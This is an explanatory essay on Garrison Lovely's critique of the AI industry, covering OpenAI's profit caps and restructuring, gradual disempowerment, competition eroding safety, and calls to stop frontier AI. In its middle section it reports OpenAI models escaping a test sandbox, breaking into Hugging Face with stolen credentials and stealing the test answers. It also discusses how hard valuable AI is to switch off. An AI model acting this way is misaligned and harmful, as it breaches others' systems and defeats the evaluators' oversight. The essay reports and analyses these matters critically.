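Lovely also considers the objection that if Google's staff block a contract, another company will take it. He answers that workers at OpenAI and SpaceX have leverage too, and that one success can inspire others. Project Maven counts against this answer, since Palantir took over the contract and Google later returned to military work. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to stop their employers from trying to replace human labor.

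### OpenAI's promise to share

OpenAI once promised to share its profits, and Lovely followed that promise for years. The company began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* reports that returns on Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion were capped at 100 times that sum, or $100 billion. Any profit beyond the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. According to ProMarket, OpenAI told investors in its agreements to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." Altman explained the cap in 2021 by saying that with very powerful AI "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely."

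In an interview about his 2024 essay, Lovely told the radio show This Is Hell! that OpenAI's nonprofit could do as it liked with profits above the caps. OpenAI said it would share the proceeds with the world, but Lovely said "there's no mechanism to ensure that happens." He was right to distrust the promise, though it failed earlier than he described, when OpenAI removed the caps before there were any excess profits for the nonprofit to share.

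In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps. The following May, Altman said that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Lovely replied in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that if competition really ruled out enormous profits, the caps would never take effect and investors would have little reason to oppose them. This is also his best answer to people who expect competition to pass the gains to consumers. The investors' opposition to the caps shows that they thought huge profits were possible, although they could be wrong.

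The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and the promise of more shares if OpenAI's value grew more than tenfold in 15 years. Lovely (2025), in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, admitted that the stake was worth more than the tens of billions he had predicted.

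Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If investors would never have reached their profit caps, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake is probably worth more than its old claim on profits above those caps. But Lovely considers a scenario, based on the work of the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the great majority of that and Microsoft less than one percent. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before any extra shares. So the nonprofit gave up the most in the future where machines do the work and the public most needs a share of the profits.

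Legal experts told Lovely that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its charitable mission. He concluded that the decision was political. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI's executives had privately suggested that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way. The officials did win some concessions, including a safety committee with the power to halt the release of a model. The case is evidence that elected officials can find it hard to confront a company that matters so much to the economy. But it is only one case about a charity, and a tax is harder to escape than a voluntary pledge.

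### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Some AI researchers have reached similar conclusions without starting from socialism. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. According to the summary in *Human empowerment in an AI society*, the paper argues that people could lose control of their civilization without a machine rebellion. The economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on human participation. As AI replaces that participation, these systems could drift away from what people want.

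In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from the same year, Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of the powerful. They argue that AGI will "remove the need for regular people in our economy", and that this will change how states and companies treat them. The name alludes to the resource curse, the theory that governments funded by oil have less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, says the series is about how mass automation could drive "economic gradual disempowerment".

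Lovely's account is closer to the intelligence curse, since both describe powerful people who stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues are less concerned with owners as a class and think the owners could lose control too. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how people could keep handing power to AI systems until the AIs control the future, even if each system does what its user wants. If that is right, Lovely's winners would hold power only temporarily, and giving everyone shares in the machines wouldn't solve the problem.

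These comparisons are inferences from the arguments. Lovely mentions neither work in his posts on OpenAI's profit caps and the DeepMind union or in the published excerpt from his prologue, so the resemblance is not evidence that he borrowed from them or endorses them. The one personal link is that he quoted Turan in his 2024 essay, a year before Turan's paper with Kulveit. Turan was then president of the AI Objectives Institute, a research lab that studied how AI could intensify the existing concentration of power.

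Drago and Lovely also propose different remedies. Drago cofounded a company to combat disempowerment by building AI that serves its users, and the company later joined the AI developer Thinking Machines. Lovely wants to stop the machine that replaces all labor, which he considers dangerous and "democratically illegitimate".

### Could democracies share the gains?

Lovely accepts that voters could tax the owners, and told This Is Hell! that what happens to the extra production is a political question. The difficulty is who will have the power to decide it. *If AI makes human labor obsolete, who decides who gets to eat?* notes that most rich countries get much of their revenue from taxes on labor income, and asks who would decide what to tax once that income disappears. A government could tax profits or land instead, but it would then depend on a few owners who could threaten to leave, as OpenAI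 did.

The best answer to this worry is to act early. Voters still have jobs, unions and a government that needs their taxes, so they could write the rules before they lose any of these. The British think tank IPPR takes this approach in *Strike while AI is hot*. It argues that AI's effects on workers are not predetermined, and wants unions to have new bargaining rights over AI, workers to sit on company boards, and benefits to follow people from job to job. These proposals are close to Lovely's own politics and could do a lot of good while companies still employ people, but they would do less in a company that has no workers.

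Broad ownership goes further than a basic income because it can bring votes on how a company behaves, so it could restore some power as well as income. In *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, one speaker cites research suggesting that a large lump sum helps people more than small monthly payments because they can use it to build their own source of income. But if machines can run any business more cheaply, a share in the machines would be a safer investment than a new shop. A public fund could hold such shares for everyone. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* treats ownership as a question for the labor movement, and warns that AI will make workers harder to organize just as they need organizing more.

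Lovely's reporting on OpenAI gives a reason to design public funds carefully, though it doesn't show that public ownership would fail. OpenAI's nonprofit has a large stake in the company and the right to choose its directors, but when the restructuring went through, the two boards were identical except for one person. A public fund could have the same problem if the people running it were too close to the companies it owned.

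Norway is the obvious objection to the intelligence curse, and a problem for Lovely too. It earns a great deal from oil, saves much of the money in a public fund and remains a democracy. Norway was already democratic when it found oil, which supports making rules early, since today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI replaced human labor. But most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and their government still needs their labor and taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that few people work to produce, but no country has yet tried to remain a democracy when hardly anybody's work is needed.

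## Why he links economic competition to catastrophe, and why he wants to stop

The arguments about wages and power assume that machines obey their owners. Lovely fears that they might not, and he blames the same pursuit of profit. In his 2024 essay, he argues that the abilities that would make AI a profitable worker would also make it dangerous, and that competition pushes companies to test AI less and give it more freedom. He thinks that once a system earns enough money, it will be very hard to switch off.

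### Why a good worker could be dangerous

To run a company's computer network, an AI system would need passwords, the ability to change code and permission to act without asking first, and with all of these it could also do a great deal of damage. The essay quotes a 2023 position paper in which Hinton, Bengio and others point out that AI systems can work faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies. Employers would pay for these advantages, but the same advantages would make a system harder to stop if it did something its makers didn't want.

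Lovely worries that machines will pursue goals that people specified badly; he doesn't expect them to become malicious. One program that was supposed to remove sorting errors from a list deleted the whole list, since an empty list contains no errors. He also describes the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps designing better AI until it far surpasses people. Even without one, enough copies of a system no smarter than a person might be able to overpower humanity.

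In 2023 several skeptics, including the computer scientists Oren Etzioni and Melanie Mitchell, told Lovely that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous. That objection is now out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Stealing the answers to get a high score resembles deleting the list to remove the errors.

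In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport takes the attack as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." He has a point, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. The attack is good evidence that models can act on their own against their makers' wishes, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

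### What competition does to safety

Lovely's main example of competitive pressure is Bard, Google's first public chatbot. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google declared a "code red" and became willing to take more risk. Employees called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal discussions, but Google released it anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that cutting corners on safety largely drives AI development, and doubted that people's intentions matter much under such pressure. Bard's release shows that a company will overrule its own staff to keep up with a rival, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its staff warned of a catastrophe.

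OpenAI may have faced a test of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. According to Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism*, OpenAI promises in its safety framework to "halt further development" if a model becomes critically dangerous, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Several outside experts told Fortune that the attack may have crossed this threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it. Those steps are a real precaution, but much less than a halt to development.

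Competition also affects how much freedom companies give AI. Having a person approve each step a system takes is a safety measure, but also an expense. A company that removes the person saves a salary and gets faster results, so its rivals have a reason to do the same. An industry that wants to automate all labor will therefore want to automate the supervision of AI too.

Lovely doubts that someone could just unplug a dangerous AI system, as many people assume, because it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. He says unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. He sees the difficulty as mostly political. In *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, he writes that developers will become harder to rein in as their systems become more valuable.

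His essay describes how OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered jobs to the entire staff, and most of them threatened to leave. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The board acted mainly because it distrusted Altman, not to switch off a dangerous model, but the episode shows that a board's formal powers give it little control when investors and employees both oppose it.

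Governments have more power than boards. Nolan notes that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. This counts against the claim that nobody can switch off a valuable system. Lovely could answer that Anthropic soon restored access and that the economy did not yet depend on either model. His argument is therefore better as a reason to act early than as a prediction that governments will be helpless.

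### DeepMind's ethics board and Anthropic's refusal

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their company from commercial pressure before they sold it. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely recounts that they turned down a Facebook offer worth twice as much as Google's, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee independent ethical oversight. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and they stayed. In early 2025 Google dropped its policy against AI applications "likely to cause harm".

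This is better evidence than Bard because the founders gave up a fortune in exchange for the promise and still couldn't make Google keep it. Lovely concludes that promises with nothing to back them up are marketing.

Lovely himself treats Anthropic as an exception to the pattern of companies putting profit first. Early in 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously given only to companies tied to hostile governments. A company's leaders can therefore sometimes put a principle ahead of a contract, and any version of Lovely's argument that assumes they only pursue profit is wrong.

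But the Pentagon got its AI from OpenAI, Google and others instead. And Anthropic refused only certain uses of its models while it kept building more powerful ones. Lovely notes that the government now depends on Anthropic more than ever because the company's Mythos model is so good at hacking. If Anthropic can refuse because its models are so capable, even a principled company has a reason to stay in the race.

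### The Alignment Polycrisis

Lovely thinks the usual account of alignment leaves out this pressure. In *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, he replaces that account with what he calls the Alignment Polycrisis, which has technical, normative, economic and geopolitical layers. He describes the layers only briefly, but there are recent examples of them.

Technical alignment means getting machines to do what you want. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, but the models stole the answers instead.

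Normative alignment means wanting the right things. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept its terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei feared that the government would use AI to build profiles of citizens and their loyalties. A model could do this perfectly, with no technical problem, and still lack normative alignment.

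The economic layer is the pressure on companies to do only as much alignment as helps them compete. Some alignment helps, since nobody wants to buy a bookkeeping system that steals. But companies have too little reason to prevent rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. To use invented numbers, suppose another month of testing would cost a company $100 million in sales and prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The testing is worth $1 billion to society on average. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so avoiding the risk is worth at most $50 million to its owners. They will skip the testing even if the law makes the company liable for all the damage.

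Geopolitical rivalry adds to the pressure. When a TIME reporter asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, whether Google had dropped its harm policy to keep pursuing AGI, Hassabis denied it and pointed to geopolitical uncertainty. If executives in China reason the same way about America, each country speeds up out of fear of the other, which increases the other's fear. Lovely calls this a self-fulfilling race and thinks people in the industry often invoke foreign enemies cynically.

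He concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for solving the problems the industry is creating. It isn't sufficient because an obedient machine could serve a dictator or a monopoly, and would still put the bookkeeper out of work. This is convincing if alignment means only obedience. But if it also means choosing good goals, a machine that helps a dictator isn't aligned, and the hard question is who chooses the goals.

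Lovely thinks alignment isn't necessary because nobody has to align a machine that nobody builds. This holds only as long as everyone refrains from building it. If a stop failed in one country, alignment would matter a great deal. Existing models also need alignment, as Hugging Face's experience showed. Lovely's argument is a good reason not to rely on alignment research, but it doesn't justify doing less of it.

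Lovely applied the same idea to the Hugging Face attack in an August 2026 essay for TIME. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, he describes the essay as about what the AI safety response to the attack missed, and says that getting the AI that people want "is about more than just safety".

### From a pause button to a stop

For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely's main policy recommendation was to "build a pause button", the technical and legal means that would let governments halt or slow frontier AI development. He liked the proposal because it seemed impossible to object to, even for people who thought AI was not yet dangerous. By the end he thought being hard to object to was most of its appeal. He admits in the preorder notice that he "wasn't actually being serious" because he had been trying to look serious to powerful people.

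Lovely explains the change in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a post from July 2026. Once he had named the industry the Obsoleting Project, building a button that might eventually pause it seemed ridiculous to him. His stronger reason is that he could not see what it would mean to align machines that replace all labor "in a world ruled by despots and their imitators".

Lovely's demand to stop depends more on his argument about labor and power than on the risk of extinction. Someone who fears only extinction could reasonably support a pause that gives researchers time to make alignment work. A pause makes less sense if the companies' goal is itself wrong, because they would still have that goal when the pause ended.

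The post was a response to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The signatories warned that companies are automating AI research and that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

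The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Experts told the magazine that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it, so the companies want a neutral body to check that everyone has slowed at once.

Lovely welcomed the letter as a call for a pause button but objected that it didn't go far enough. The letter complicates his picture of the industry, since some of its most powerful people asked for tools that could one day limit their own companies. But they gave the same reason he does, that competition prevents any company from stopping by itself. They also gave up little by signing, since the letter committed nobody to slow down.

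He objects more to the letter's aim than to the tools. To stop the Obsoleting Project, a government would need to know who was training powerful models and be able to intervene, which is what a pause button is for.

### What would stop, and what would remain

Lovely does not want to get rid of deep learning. AI Reform, a website that promotes his position, promises to work toward "the version of AI that the industry sells, but doesn't actually make." In a reply on the EA Forum, where he posts as Garrison, he quoted a passage from the book that separates reformers from the traditional AI safety camp. According to the passage, reformers expect no purely technical solution to AI's problems and look mainly to governance.

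This leaves the difficult question of which AI systems to stop. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding model, does one scientific job and would presumably be allowed. Newport similarly says that AI is not the same thing as large language models. But the same language model can help a nurse write notes, replace a typist and do AI research, so even a slight improvement makes it a more useful tool while also bringing it closer to the machine Lovely wants to stop.

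The automation of AI research may be the best place to start. Lovely thinks the path to obsolescence begins there, and the people who signed the July letter share this worry. But a law would have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, and even that line is blurry. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing most of the new code in its codebase, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped speed up the chips it ran on. Companies would also have every reason to describe replacement as help.

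Governments could instead limit the computing power that companies use to train a model. That is easier to measure, but researchers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time. Either rule would probably leave today's models in use. Some of those can already do part of people's work, so a successful stop would prevent the worst outcome for labor but would not undo the harm already done.

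### The Nuclear Freeze

Lovely thinks the public could win mainly because of the Nuclear Freeze movement of the early 1980s, which he covers in the book's final chapter. The movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. Ronald Reagan had begun his presidency with a large arms buildup, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with Moscow that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Lovely credits the movement with Reagan's reversal. This history and the growing public concern about AI convinced him that stopping is "ambitious, but eminently achievable."

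The precedent suggests that public pressure can help move a president who starts out hostile. But the superpowers never agreed to the freeze, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also contributed a lot to the treaty. Missiles are also easier to count than training runs, which take place inside data centers that are used for many other things. And no private investor stood to make trillions of dollars from a larger nuclear arsenal.

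In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) draws a more skeptical lesson from the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. Wilson describes a Cold War "doctrine of development without deployment", under which experts gained money and power by advising the government while weapons research continued. This history supports Lovely's suspicion of the pause button, because governments could pay experts for years to design ways of slowing AI while the companies kept developing it.

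### China, lost benefits and enforcement

The most common objection to any slowdown is that China would take the lead. Altman raised it in the Senate in 2023. Lovely answers by citing a Foreign Affairs article by Helen Toner and two political scientists, who reported that Chinese language models were two to three years behind and relied heavily on copying foreign research. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too. But that estimate is from 2023 and is too old to settle the question now.

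Lovely also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic AI safety researcher, who says it is not in China's interest "to commit suicide along with the rest of humanity." This is a good reply if AGI would kill everyone, but a poor one if AGI would obey its owners and merely make workers unnecessary, because an authoritarian government might like to depend less on its people. The argument about workers, which moves Lovely from wanting a pause to wanting a stop, is therefore the part of his case least likely to persuade Beijing.

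Marc Andreessen objects that any slowdown would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths a form of murder. The number of deaths depends on how long the slowdown lasts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that building it now carries a 5 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss from building it is then 400 million lives, as many as AGI would save in 67 years. A ten-year pause that removed the danger would be well worth it, since AGI would have saved 60 million lives in that time. A permanent stop would eventually lose more lives than it saved, unless we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. Andreessen's objection is therefore much stronger against a stop than against a pause, although Lovely could keep specialized medical AI to prevent some of the deaths.

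A stop is also harder to enforce, because it has to last. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, agrees that AI risks terrible harm but argues that people can't uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it. Lovely can reply that a stop doesn't require uninventing AI, since only a few very rich companies can build the most advanced models. That advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. A lasting stop might require something like Yudkowsky's proposal to put all AI hardware in a limited number of data centers under international supervision.

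Other campaigners ask for less. In July 2026 a few hundred people marched through San Francisco to demand that the head of every major AI lab commit to pausing if all the other labs credibly do the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined them because the demand was clear and "could conceivably be met", as he put it in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). He did not want to outlaw language models, and thought that businesses and researchers could spend decades using the ones that exist. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, had already written that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

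A conditional promise directly addresses the problem Hendrycks described, because no company has to fall behind by keeping it. But a single lab can release all the others from it by refusing. The promise is still more achievable than a stop, and it would create the verification system that a stop needs.

Lovely is betting that a larger demand will attract more people. Most Americans oppose building human-level AI, but even his favorable reviewers describe the remedy more mildly than he does. Publishers Weekly, quoted on his book's website, warns of "allowing AI to develop without oversight", and Jacobin says managing the risks will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. A reader could agree with both and still want AI companies to be better regulated rather than to end their central project.
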